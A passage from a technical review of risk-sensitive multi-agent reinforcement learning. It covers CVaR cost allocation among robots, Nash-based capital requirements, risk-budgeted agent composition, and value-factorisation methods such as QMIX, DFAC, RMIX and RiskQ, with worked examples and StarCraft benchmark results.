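Each robot's charge is its own average loss over the team's worst 5% of runs. A and B each fail on 4 of those 5 percentage points, so each is charged 80. C fails on 1.16 of them, so its charge is 23.2. The charges add up to 183.2. The charges for A and B are not reduced because all their failures occur in the team's worst runs, while most of C's failures occur in other runs.

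This is an instance of the Euler allocation, which charges each member the rate at which the team's risk grows as that member's losses grow. If C's losses all became 1% larger, the team's CVaR would rise by 0.232. For losses without jumps, the charge is $\mathbb{E}[L_i \mid L > \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)]$, where $L$ is the total loss. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) uses this formula for the business units of a bank. The formula fails for all-or-nothing losses, as does the similar shortcut for CVaR itself. Here it averages over only the runs on which A and B fail, and gives charges of 100, 100 and 4, a total that is 20.8 too high.

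Chen and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, no group of members is charged more than the risk it would have as a separate team. Only one division of the three robots' risk passes this test. A and C alone would have a CVaR of 103.2, so their combined charge can't exceed that, and B's must be at least 80. By the same argument, A's charge must be at least 80, which leaves 23.2 for C. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) credits the mathematician Denault with showing that Euler allocation is the only rule that never charges a member more than its stand-alone risk. But an equal split of about 61 each would also meet that condition here. The test has to include groups to rule out this split, which would charge A and C 122 together, more than their limit of 103.2.

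A designer can use the charges in training by subtracting a multiple of each agent's charge from its mean return. For a summed loss and $\alpha$ = 5%, the charge weights the agent's loss by 20 on the team's worst 5% of runs and by 0 on all others. Chen and colleagues call such weights shadow prices, and suggest taxes based on them to align firms' decisions with the regulator's goals. The training program needs the team's total loss to identify the worst runs.

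Applying the same principle to VaR gives a perverse result. The team's VaR is 100, and the team loses exactly 100 only on runs where C fails alone. C is therefore charged the entire 100, and the two robots that always fail together are charged nothing.

Ties can also leave the charges undetermined. If two robots each fail on 4% of runs but never together, 8% of runs tie for worst, but the calculation uses only 5% of all runs. Depending on which of the tied runs we pick, the two robots' charges can range from 20 and 80 to 80 and 20. Chen and colleagues don't specify how to choose them.

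### How stable are the charges?

The estimated charges depend on a small number of bad runs. In 1,000 test runs, A and B would fail together about 40 times, give or take 6. If they fail together 34 times, the worst 50 runs include 16 in which C fails alone, and C's estimated charge is about 35. If they fail together 46 times, the worst 50 include only 4 such runs, and the estimate is about 12, even though C's behaviour is the same. Simulation methods such as those in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* can concentrate on the rare bad cases, but they need a model of how the losses depend on each other, and designers often don't know this. Charges for VaR are even harder to estimate because they depend on runs at exactly the threshold. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) states that in general they "cannot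 easily be calculated or estimated".

Even exact charges apply only to the team they were calculated for. If the hospital retires B, A's charge falls from 80 to 51.6 and C's more than doubles to 51.6, although neither robot has changed. A charge measured in one team therefore can't serve as a safety rating for an agent that will join another. The charges also keep changing during training, because all the agents' policies are changing at once.

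The incentives are correct only for small changes. Suppose A could move to a route of its own, which would cut the team's CVaR by 73.7, from 183.2 to 109.5. With ties split evenly, each robot's charge would then be 36.5. A's charge would fall by 43.5, B's would fall by the same amount although B did nothing, and C's would rise by 13.3. If A lost 60 by moving, the move would be worthwhile for the team but not for A. Penalising every robot for the whole team's CVaR would fix this, but each robot's penalty would then also depend on failures it had no part in.

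### Charges from a Nash equilibrium

Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, derive the charges from a game between banks. They split the aggregation function into one part per bank, such as each bank's repayments to society. Each bank holds the smallest reserve that keeps its own part acceptable, given what the others hold. In a Nash equilibrium, no bank can reduce its reserve further without making its part unacceptable. If the risk measure is coherent and every part is acceptable, the whole system is acceptable.

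An equilibrium exists if a unit of reserve held by another bank always helps a bank less, by a fixed factor $c < 1$, than a unit it holds itself. The equilibrium is provably unique when $c$ is below $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ banks. With two banks this condition always holds, but with ten it requires $c < 1/9$. The number of equilibria can also depend on how the aggregation function is split into parts. In one example with three banks, one split gives a single equilibrium and another gives infinitely many.

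If reserves enter after aggregation and the aggregation function is a plain sum with the natural split, each member's charge equals its stand-alone risk. Our three robots would each be charged 80, or 240 in total, and C would get no credit for using a separate route. The allocation is less simple when reserves go to members before aggregation and losses can spread.

Ararat and Feinstein tested that case with a clearing model. For two banks with random shocks and CVaR at the worst 5%, the equilibrium reserves totaled 1.759, which is 1.8% more than the smallest acceptable total of 1.728. They also calculated reserves as if the shocks were comonotone, which requires only each bank's own loss distribution. The total rose to 1.803, and they prove that in this model such reserves are enough however the shocks are related.

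They then used data on 87 European banks. The smallest acceptable total was about €728 billion, and the equilibrium needed only €4.7 million more. The solution with that smallest total gave a few banks large negative requirements that other banks had to offset. The equilibrium avoided this. So the equilibrium can add little to the total and arguably be fairer. But the test used one fixed shock, a loss of 10% of each bank's exposures, so it doesn't show how the equilibrium handles uncertainty about which banks will fail together.

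### Choosing which agents to combine

A designer can also divide the permitted probability of failure among the agents. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) does this when choosing a sequence of agents for a task. For example, a drone might reach a room by two routes, with a different trained controller for each leg. Each agent's loss measures violations of requirements such as safety or privacy, and the team's loss is the largest of these. The goal is to find the sequence whose team loss has the lowest VaR.

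Checking every sequence can take too long, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network of options. The algorithm, BucketedVaR, instead gives each agent a share $\alpha_i$ of the total budget $\alpha$ and uses the bound

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(\max_i L_i\big) \le \max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_i}(L_i), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = \alpha.$$

This holds because the team's loss exceeds the right-hand side, $q$, only if some agent's loss does. Agent $i$'s loss exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha_i$, so the team's loss exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The algorithm divides the budget into small increments and works through the network from the start. At each point it stores the best partial sequence for every amount of budget used so far, and builds longer sequences from these.

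The bound holds however the agents' losses are related. Shabadi and Alur need independence only to prove that the bound is tight. If the losses are independent, the budget is 10% and samples are unlimited, the target is the 90% quantile of the best sequence's loss, and the reported value is at most the 90.5% quantile. They argue that independence is plausible because the losses depend on how agents behave, not on whether they succeed. That seems optimistic, since each agent starts from the state in which the previous one finished, and agents built on the same model may share its flaws.

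When losses are correlated, the algorithm overestimates the risk. If eight identical agents always had the same loss and each received an equal share of a 10% budget, the true probability of exceeding the reported value would be 1.25%. The overestimate is safe for a single sequence but can distort the choice between sequences, because the algorithm does not account for failures that happen together, which lower the risk under a maximum rule.

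BucketedVaR found the same sequence as an exhaustive search every time in tests on four simulated control tasks. On a navigation task with eight agents per sequence and a 10% budget, 91.2% of new runs stayed below the reported value, close to the 90% target. One agent received 23% of the budget and another received none. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With the 10,000 samples used and 95% confidence, it ensures only that the reported value is above roughly the median loss for this task. Narrowing the error to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples.

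Shabadi and Alur also tested correlated losses, using artificial agents with

$$L_i = \rho\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; X_i,$$

where $C$ is a shock common to all the agents, $X_i$ is agent $i$'s own, and both are normally distributed. They found the estimates reasonable up to $\rho = 0.5$, while at $\rho = 1$ the approximation broke down. They call $\rho$ the correlation, but the correlation between two agents' losses in this formula is $\rho^2$, so the method held up only to a correlation of 0.25. Normal losses are also a mild test, because unless they are perfectly correlated, their most extreme values rarely coincide. The experiment doesn't cover agents that behave independently on most runs and then all fail at once.

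## How can a team's return distribution be split into parts that agents use alone?

Dividing the team's CVaR among the robots requires a record of each robot's loss, which a team with a single shared reward doesn't have. Factorisation methods need only the shared reward. During training, a central program learns a utility function for each agent and a rule that combines the utilities into an estimate of the team's return. After training, the program discards the rule, and each agent chooses the action with the highest utility under its own function.

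Splitting a team's return distribution among agents only works if their separate choices also form the team's best joint action. By 2018, researchers had ways to ensure this for average returns. Risk is harder because a rule that ranks actions correctly by average return can rank them incorrectly by VaR or CVaR.

### Splitting an average

Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, $u_i$ its next action, and $Q_{\text{team}}(h,u)$ the team's average return after the joint action $u$. The utilities $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ satisfy the individual-global-max condition (IGM) if

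$$\arg\max_u Q_{\text{team}}(h,u) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(h_1,u_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{u_n} Q_n(h_n,u_n)\Big).$$

Under IGM, the team maximises its average return when every agent maximises its own utility. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. Five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but with IGM, a program can find the best one by comparing 50 individual utilities. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) calls this approach a dominant paradigm in multi-agent learning with central training.

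The simplest method, the value decomposition network (VDN), adds the utilities: $Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i$. An agent that raises its own term raises the total, whatever the others do. QMIX, a more flexible method, allows any mixing function $M$ that never falls when a utility rises:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = M(Q_1,\dots,Q_n \mid s), \qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

The mixing can depend on the full state $s$ of the environment. A second network takes $s$ as input and outputs non-negative weights for $M$. To train either method, the program compares $Q_{\text{team}}$ with the shared reward plus the discounted $Q_{\text{team}}$ at the next time step, and adjusts all the networks to shrink the gap.

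QMIX can't represent every task that satisfies IGM. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right corridor. The team earns 10 if robot A goes left and B goes right, 8 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they share a corridor. For A to choose left, its utility must be higher for left than for right. A monotone mixer then can't lower the team's value when A switches from right to left, but that switch should cut the value from 8 to 0 if B is in the left corridor. Tasks that reward agents for keeping apart often have this structure.

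QPLEX, a later method, handles such tasks. It splits each utility into the value of the agent's best action and a penalty for choosing anything else, and multiplies each penalty by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action. No penalty applies when every agent takes its best action, so the weights can't change which joint action is best.

### From averages to distributions

*DFAC Framework* (Sun, Lee and Lee, 2021) extended factorisation to whole return distributions. Each agent has a random utility $Z_i$, and the team has a random return $Z_{\text{team}}$. The paper's distributional version of IGM requires that the actions maximising the mean of each agent's $Z_i$ together form a joint action that maximises the mean of $Z_{\text{team}}$.

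Feeding the random utilities into the old mixing function works for VDN, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but it can fail for QMIX. In a longer 2023 version of the work, Sun and colleagues give an example with one agent and the mixing function $M(Z) = e^Z$. One action always returns 2. The other returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.5 and the agent prefers the first action. After mixing, the means are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for the first action and $(e^0 + e^3)/2 \approx 10.54$ for the second, so the order is reversed. The exponential stretches high returns more than low ones, which favours the action whose returns are more spread out.

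DFAC avoids this by separating the mean from the shape of the distribution:

$$Z_{\text{team}} = \underbrace{M(Q_1,\dots,Q_n \mid s)}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (Z_i - Q_i)}_{\text{shape}}, \qquad Q_i = \mathbb{E}[Z_i].$$

Sun and colleagues allow other formulas for the shape, as long as its mean is always zero. The mean of the team's return is then the value QMIX would have calculated, so the distributional condition holds whenever IGM held for the original method. In the example, the two actions get team means of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which puts them in the right order again.

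The program still has to work out the distribution of the sum in the shape term. The exact answer depends on how the agents' returns are related. If the program assumes independence, it can pair every possible return of one agent with every possible return of the others, but ten agents with 51 possible returns each have about $10^{17}$ combinations. Rounding the result after each added agent makes the calculation feasible at some cost in accuracy. DFAC's main versions use a quantile mixture, which simply adds the agents' quantile functions:

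$$F^{-1}_{\text{team}}(\tau) = \sum_i \beta_i\, F_i^{-1}(\tau), \qquad \beta_i \ge 0.$$

The computation needed to add the agents' quantiles grows linearly with the number of agents. The result is the correct distribution when the returns are comonotone and an approximation otherwise. For two agents that each return 0 or 3 with equal probability, adding quantiles gives a total of 0 or 6, whereas independent returns would total 3 half the time.

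Sun and colleagues accept this error because they use the distribution mainly to help the networks learn better averages. They recommend the technique only where errors in the distribution's shape are tolerable. DFAC learns distributions, but its agents still choose every action by its mean, so they are not cautious.

### Mixing the agents' own CVaRs

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RMIX*, had agents choose by CVaR instead. At each step, RMIX works as follows:

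1. Each agent's network outputs a set of possible returns for every action, with their probabilities.
2. A second network, the risk-level predictor, picks a worst fraction $\alpha_i$ for that agent at that moment.
3. The agent calculates $C_i$, the average of the worst $\alpha_i$ of the returns, for each action, and takes the action with the highest $C_i$.
4. During training, a QMIX mixer combines these values into $C_{\text{tot}} = M(C_1,\dots,C_n)$.

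The predictor divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal levels. It scores each level by comparing the agent's current return distribution with a summary of its history, and uses the level with the highest score as $\alpha_i$. In one replay of a StarCraft II battle, a wounded unit walking alone had a low $\alpha_i$. Near the end, with many teammates around and few enemies left, its $\alpha_i$ was 1, which makes CVaR the ordinary mean.

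No agent has its own reward, so RMIX uses $C_i$ in place of one to train the individual distributions. The target for an agent's return distribution is $C_i$ plus the agent's discounted return from the next situation. But $C_i$ already summarises the long-run return, so if an agent's return estimate is a steady 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 10 + 9 = 19. The learned distributions therefore don't describe losses that any agent suffered, and the CVaRs calculated from them are not stand-alone risks in the usual sense.

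The combined value isn't the team's CVaR either. Qiu and colleagues write that $C_{\text{tot}}$ "is not the global CVaR value", because modelling the team's distribution alongside the individual ones was too hard. To see what it is instead, look at its training target:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,u) + \gamma \max_{u'} C_{\text{tot}}(s',u')\Big].$$

This is an average. Suppose the team makes only one decision, so there is no next situation and the target is the average reward. A cautious joint action always loses 4. A fast one gains 5 on every run but also loses 100 on 4% of runs. Their average returns are −4 and +1, so $C_{\text{tot}}$ is higher for the fast action if the networks fit the target well. Yet the CVaR of the team's loss over the worst 5% of runs is 75 for the fast action and 4 for the cautious one.

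Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in general form in *RiskQ*. RMIX selects the joint action with the highest mixed value, not the one whose team return has the best risk measure. They conclude that the agents' choices are guaranteed to match the team's risk-sensitive choice only at $\alpha = 1$, where the objective is risk-neutral.

RMIX can still be useful for reducing overestimation. A learner that always takes the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick ones that are too high, and Qiu and colleagues prove that lowering the risk level reduces this bias. So if RMIX outperforms QMIX on a task, the cause may be more accurate estimates of the average return rather than better control of the team's risk.

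### The RIGM principle

Shen and colleagues state directly what a risk-sensitive factorisation should achieve. Let $\psi$ be a risk measure applied to returns, so that higher values are better. The random utilities satisfy the risk-sensitive individual-global-max principle (RIGM) if

$$\arg\max_u \psi\big(Z_{\text{team}}(h,u)\big) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} \psi\big(Z_1(h_1,u_1)\big),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{u_n} \psi\big(Z_n(h_n,u_n)\big)\Big).$$

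This condition reduces to DFAC's when $\psi$ is the mean, and to the original IGM when the returns are also deterministic. All agents must use the same risk measure at the same risk level, whereas RMIX gives each agent its own level.

RIGM guarantees that the agents find the joint action that ranks highest under the learned model of $Z_{\text{team}}$, but that model can misestimate the team's real risk.

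Shen and colleagues then prove (Theorem 1) that simply replacing average utilities with random ones in methods that satisfy IGM for averages, such as VDN and QMIX, doesn't guarantee RIGM. In the VDN example, each of two agents can choose action $a$, which returns 0.25 or 1, or action $b$, which returns 0 or 100, with equal probability in each case. The risk measure is VaR at 50%, which here is the lower of the two middle values. It is 0.25 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so both agents choose $a$. But the team's VaR is 1.25 if both choose $a$ and 100 if both choose $b$.

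These numbers hold only if the agents' returns are independent, although Shen and colleagues write $Z_1 = Z_2$. If both agents always drew the same outcome, the team's VaR would be 0.5 when both choose $a$ and 0 when both choose $b$, so the agents would be right to choose $a$. Whether VDN satisfies RIGM can therefore depend on how the agents' returns are related.

Theorem 2 covers methods that satisfy the distributional condition, including DFAC. The problem with DFAC is that it applies the mixing function to the means but not to the spread around them. Shen and colleagues' example uses a measure that considers only the best possible outcome, but cautious measures have the same problem. Suppose a single agent chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble with equally likely outcomes of 0 and 6, the mixing function multiplies by 10, and $\psi$ averages the worse half of the outcomes. The agent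 takes the certain 2, because the gamble scores 0. DFAC puts the team's return at 20 for the certain action and at 27 or 33 for the gamble, because the gamble's mean rises from 3 to 30 while its outcomes stay 3 away from the mean. The learned team model therefore prefers the gamble, at 27 against 20. The version of DFAC built on VDN doesn't have this problem, because its mixing function is a plain sum, which keeps mean and spread in proportion.

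Theorem 3 is about DRIMA, a method from Son, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which has separate risk settings for teammates' random actions and for the environment. According to *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DRIMA learns a joint value of its own alongside a transformed one that the agents' utilities can reproduce. The theorem concerns the transformed value, which applies a monotone mixer to one quantile at a time:

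$$F^{-1}_{\text{team}}(\tau) = M\big(F_1^{-1}(\tau),\dots,F_n^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

This works for VaR, which depends on a single quantile, but it can fail for measures that average several quantiles. Let $M$ be the sum of the cubes of the agents' returns, let $a$ return 3 for certain, and let $b$ return 0 or 5 with equal probability. Each agent chooses $a$ because its mean is 3 and the mean of $b$ is 2.5, but the team's mean is 54 if both choose $a$ and 125 if both choose $b$.

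Shen and colleagues give this example only for the mean, but it adapts easily to a cautious measure such as the average of the worst 5% of runs. If $b$ returns 0 on 2.5% of runs and 5 on the rest, its worst 5% average 2.5, so the agents again prefer $a$. But the team's worst 5% average 54 for two $a$'s and 125 for two $b$'s. The cubes favour spread-out returns within the tail, just as the exponential favoured them in the whole distribution.

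### Adding quantiles

Shen and colleagues' method, RiskQ, builds each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same level:

$$F^{-1}_{\text{team}}(\tau; u) = \sum_i k_i\, F_i^{-1}(\tau; u_i), \qquad k_i \ge 0.$$

This is the quantile mixture from DFAC, except that it now supplies the whole distribution, including the mean, and the program learns the weights. Recall that a distortion risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, with weights $w(\tau)$. For any such measure,

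$$\psi\big(Z_{\text{team}}(u)\big) = \int_0^1 w(\tau) \sum_i k_i\, F_i^{-1}(\tau;u_i)\, d\tau = \sum_i k_i\, \psi\big(Z_i(u_i)\big).$$

Each term on the right depends on only one agent's action, and no weight is negative. So the sum is largest when every agent maximises its own $\psi(Z_i)$, as RIGM requires. The argument is shorter for VaR because a single quantile at $\tau = \alpha$ replaces the integral. This is Theorem 4 of the paper.

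For example, suppose robot A has weight 1 and robot B has weight 2. Driving safely gives A a return of 2, while driving fast gives it 0 or 6 with equal probability. For B, driving safely gives a return of 1, and driving fast gives 0 or 3.

| A's choice | B's choice | Team return in the worse half | Team return in the better half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safe | Fast | 2 | 8 | 5 |
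| Fast | Safe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Fast | Fast | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Each robot alone prefers to drive safely if the measure is the average of the worse half, and to drive fast if it is the mean. The team has the same preference in both cases.

The proof requires weights that don't change with the quantile or with the actions under comparison. They may change with the state and the agents' histories, since these are fixed when the agents choose. RiskQ calculates the weights with an attention mechanism, a network component that learns how much each agent matters in a given situation. RiskQ's mixer receives the agents' quantiles as well as the state and histories, so a programmer who wants the guarantee must calculate the weights without the quantiles.

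RiskQ is trained by quantile regression on the team's return distribution. The target is the shared reward plus the discounted team return from the next step onward, assuming every agent then takes the action with the highest $\psi(Z_i)$. RIGM ensures that these actions together form the joint action the model ranks highest. Such updates do not always converge, however.

Most of the tests used the Wang measure at a setting of 0.75, not CVaR. This measure counts all outcomes but gives more weight to bad ones. The worst half of the runs gets about 77% of the weight and the worst 5% gets about 19%, whereas CVaR at 5% would put all the weight on that worst 5%. A team trained this way is cautious in general, but much less focused on rare disasters than readers might expect from the word "risk".

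RiskQ gives up some flexibility to get its guarantee. A weighted sum can't represent the task with two corridors, where the benefit to the team of A going left depends on where B goes. Shen and colleagues tried more flexible variants. One, RiskQ-QMIX, applies a monotone mixer to each quantile, as DRIMA does, but they prove RIGM for it only with VaR. Another adds a correction term that removes the limits on what the model can represent and keeps the guarantee for both VaR and distortion measures. Neither did better than the plain version on the two battle maps they tried.

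*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to a group of small power grids. Each microgrid has solar panels, a turbine and a battery, and they all share a limited connection to the main grid. If their combined shortfall exceeds the limit, some customers lose power, so the risk comes largely from shortfalls that coincide. The agents set power levels, which vary continuously, so they can't score every option. Each agent therefore chooses its actions with a separate policy network, and training uses the factorised risk value as the baseline for evaluating those actions. RIGM applies to agents that maximise their utilities, so here it shapes the training but doesn't guarantee what the policy networks will choose.

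After training, the method divides the group's costs among the microgrids by the Shapley value. This charges each microgrid the average amount it adds to the group's expected cost plus CVaR, over all the orders in which the microgrids could join the group. The calculation needs the best achievable result for every possible subgroup, which means 1,023 optimisations for ten microgrids. The division does not affect how the agents act, because they are trained on the group's reward.

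### When the training environment may be wrong

RMIX, DRIMA and RiskQ all learn from a training environment and assume that the real one behaves the same way. If the hospital's simulator underestimates how often a corridor is blocked, robots can satisfy RIGM perfectly and still take bad risks. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, consider a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments around the training one. They score each joint action by its average return in the worst environment of the set:

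$$Q^{\text{rob}}_{\text{team}}(h,u) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} Q^{P}_{\text{team}}(h,u).$$

Their principle, distributionally robust IGM or DrIGM, requires the agents' separate choices to maximise this score.

Suppose a plan loses 100 on 4% of runs in the simulator, and on up to 6% in the other environments of the set. A robust learner would assign the plan a loss of 6, its average in the worst environment, whereas RiskQ with CVaR at 5% would assign it 80, using the simulator alone. Neither method calculates the CVaR in the worst environment, which is 100.

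Qu and colleagues show that having each agent assume its own worst case to protect itself can mislead the team. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and there are two possible environments.

| Joint action | Team value in environment 1 | Team value in environment 2 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
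| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In each environment, the team's value is the sum of the two agents' utilities. Agent 1's utilities for its two actions are 0 and 0.3 in environment 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 in environment 2. If it judges each action by its lower utility, it compares 0 with 0.1 and chooses action 2. Agent 2 likewise compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses action 1. Their joint choice has a worst-case value of 0.6, although 0.7 was available. Agent 1 judged its first action by environment 1 and its second by environment 2, but only one of these environments can be real.

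Qu and colleagues solve this by having all agents use the utilities from one shared environment, the one that is worst for the team. They prove that DrIGM then holds, assuming that the consequences of each joint action can vary separately, so that the set of environments includes every combination of those consequences. One environment can then be the worst for all joint actions at once, and agents that share it make the team's best robust choice.

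The two environments in the example don't meet this assumption, and having all the agents use the same one doesn't help. Both give 0.7 at the team's best robust actions, so either counts as the worst. If the agents all use environment 1, they choose (2, 1), which has a worst-case value of 0.6. If they all use environment 2, they choose (1, 2), which has a worst-case value of 0.4.

In practice the training program doesn't search for the worst environment. It trains a robust VDN, QMIX or similar network on a lower target. For one type of set, anything at all may happen next with probability $\rho$, and the worst possibility is a failure state with no further reward. The target becomes

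$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\, Q^{\text{rob}}_{\text{team}}(h',u'),$$

where $u'$ combines the agents' own best next actions. This is the same as ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the effective factor is 0.891.

For the other type of model error, the environment may shift a probability of up to $\rho$ from the best next situations to the failure state. The worst-case average is then $1-\rho$ times the average over the lowest $1-\rho$ share of next values, which is a CVaR of the next value at a very mild level. The training formula is a version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's. Protecting against this kind of model error therefore adds a small amount of risk aversion at every step.

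If the real environment belongs to the set, the robust value of every joint action is at most its true value in that environment. This lower bound applies to the average return, not the tail, and it holds for the exact robust values, which a trained network only approximates. Qu and colleagues also assume that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. A wet floor that no robot can detect would violate that assumption.

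The designer has to choose $\rho$ without knowing how wrong the simulator is. A larger set is more likely to contain the real environment but makes the team more conservative. In Qu and colleagues' StarCraft II tests with added sensor noise, the win rate rose and then fell as $\rho$ increased.

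## Do the factorised methods capture joint failures?

RiskQ builds the team's return distribution by adding the agents' quantiles at the same fraction, and the main versions of DFAC build its shape the same way. The quantiles of real returns add up like this only when the returns are comonotone, meaning that every agent's worst cases fall on the same runs. In RiskQ, and in the version of DFAC built on VDN, the model's team CVaR is therefore always a weighted sum of the agents' own CVaRs. The other versions of DFAC take the team's mean from a separate mixing function, so only the spread around the mean adds up across agents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that adding quantile functions combines the agents' returns with "a specific dependence structure".

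Adding up the robots' real losses like this would often give the wrong result. Suppose two robots each lose 100 on 4% of runs. The team CVaR at the worst 5% would come out as 160, even if the robots used different routes and failed independently. DFAC's slower alternative assumes independence, so it would give 103.2 even if they shared a route. Neither calculation uses data on how often the robots fail together.

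### Utilities are not real losses

The usual defence is that the program learns the utilities from the team's shared reward, so they can take any values that add up to the correct total. When the two robots use different routes, the team loses 200 on 0.16% of runs and 100 on another 7.68%. The program can give each robot a utility with half of the team's loss, which is 100 on 0.16% of runs and 50 on 7.68%. Adding these quantiles gives the correct team distribution, with a CVaR of 103.2. Splitting the loss in half works for any team distribution, so the comonotone assumption doesn't rule out any team distribution for a single joint action.

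Problems arise when the model has to cover several joint actions at once. Robot A has only one utility for taking route 1, whether B takes route 1 or route 2, but half of the team's loss has a different distribution in each case.

### The two-route game

A small made-up game shows when this matters. Robots A and B each choose route 1 or route 2 at the same time. Each route closes on 4% of runs, independently of the other, and every robot on a closed route receives a penalty of 100.

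| A's route | B's route | Expected team loss | Each robot's CVaR at 5% | Team CVaR at 5% | Best additive fit to the team CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 80 | 160 | 131.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 103.2 | 131.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 80 | 103.2 | 131.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 160 | 131.6 |

The expected loss is the same in every row, so methods that rank joint actions by average return, including DFAC, do not favour separating the robots. A more flexible mixing function wouldn't help, because a plain sum already fits these averages perfectly. RMIX has the same problem, since it trains its combined value on average rewards.

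RiskQ does account for the tail, but its sum can't represent a preference for taking a different route from the other robot. In any additive model, the two shared-route rows must have the same total as the two separate-route rows. The true totals are 320 and 206.4 respectively, and the least-squares fit is 131.6 in every row. RiskQ trains by quantile regression, which weights errors differently. If the program tries all four combinations equally often, one best fit is about 141.6 in every row. Either fit leaves the robots indifferent between the routes. Shen and colleagues break ties by taking the lowest-numbered action, which would put both robots on route 1.

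Some utilities break the tie correctly. If A's utility favours route 1 and B's favours route 2, the robots take separate routes, and they may well keep doing so. Suppose each robot tries the other route on 5% of training runs. A least-squares fit weighted by these runs estimates the team CVaR at 103.5 for the current arrangement and 154.6 if one robot switches alone, so neither switches. The fit badly overestimates the CVaR when the robots swap routes, giving 205.7 instead of 103.2, but swaps are too rare in training to affect the fit much.

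If the robots start out together on route 1, the same calculation gives 159.7 if both robots stay, 108.6 if one moves and 57.5 if both move. Each robot therefore prefers route 2, so they end up sharing that route. They could go back and forth until some chance difference separates them. Many of these methods also train a single network for all the agents, so two robots with the same observations would always choose the same route unless the network's input also identified the robot. In one of their tests, Sun and colleagues add an agent number to each agent's observations.

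RiskQ's residual variant can do better. It adds a correction that lowers the team's quantiles for every joint action except the one the agents currently prefer. If A slightly prefers route 1 and B route 2, the correction can lower the quantiles for shared routes enough to produce the right ranking. The variant still can't fit even this small game exactly, although Shen and colleagues describe it as free of representation limits. Robots that share a route lose nothing on 96% of runs, compared with 92.16% for robots on separate routes. Some shared-route quantiles should therefore be higher, but the correction can't raise a quantile. A simple fit puts the shared-route CVaR at 180 instead of 160, which is harmless here.

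The game has the same structure as any task in which agents should avoid depending on the same thing. An additive model might still lead to the right answer in such a task, but that would depend on where training starts and how the agents explore.

### Experiments on learned distributions and battles

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether a factorised model learns the right team distribution. Two agents each chose one of three actions, once, and the team received a random reward whose distribution depended on the combination. The researchers measured the average gap between the learned and true quantile functions. The gap was 6.50 for DDN, the version of DFAC that adds the agents' quantiles, and 7.01 for ordinary VDN. It was 0.24 for DPLEX, the version built on the more flexible QPLEX. DPLEX also found the best joint action, which had an average reward of 8, while DDN chose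 one that averaged 6. So a sum of quantiles can be far off when the task isn't additive. But the agents shared a single team reward, so the test didn't involve separate failures that might coincide.

Most of the other evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a strategy game. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. The team earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies and for winning. Sun and colleagues trained each method five times per battle, for eight million steps each time. On the five hardest standard battles, the median win rates (in percent) were:

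| Own units against enemies | VDN | DDN | QMIX | DMIX | QPLEX | DPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 8 | 0 | 84 | 13 | 49 | 0 | 44 |
| 8 against 9 | 89 | 94 | 67 | 91 | 84 | 91 |
| 10 against 12 | 89 | 97 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| 27 against 30 | 63 | 91 | 85 | 85 | 78 | 91 |
| 6 against 24 | 85 | 95 | 38 | 90 | 75 | 81 |

DDN, DMIX and DPLEX are the distributional versions of the methods to their left. Each did as well as its counterpart or better in every battle, sometimes by a lot. But their agents choose actions by the mean, so the gains come from better learning rather than caution. The additive version, DDN, won most often in all five battles, although results were mixed on six harder battles that Sun and colleagues designed. Sun and colleagues conclude that a more expressive method isn't necessarily better in these battles.

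Qiu and colleagues tested RMIX on six StarCraft battles, with five training runs each, and it led nine other methods. They also tried fixed risk levels, from 0.1 to the risk-neutral 1.0, on two of the battles. RMIX with a fixed level could also beat QMIX, but the version that adjusts its level learned faster. The results are win rates, so we can't tell whether RMIX wins by controlling risk or by overestimating returns less.

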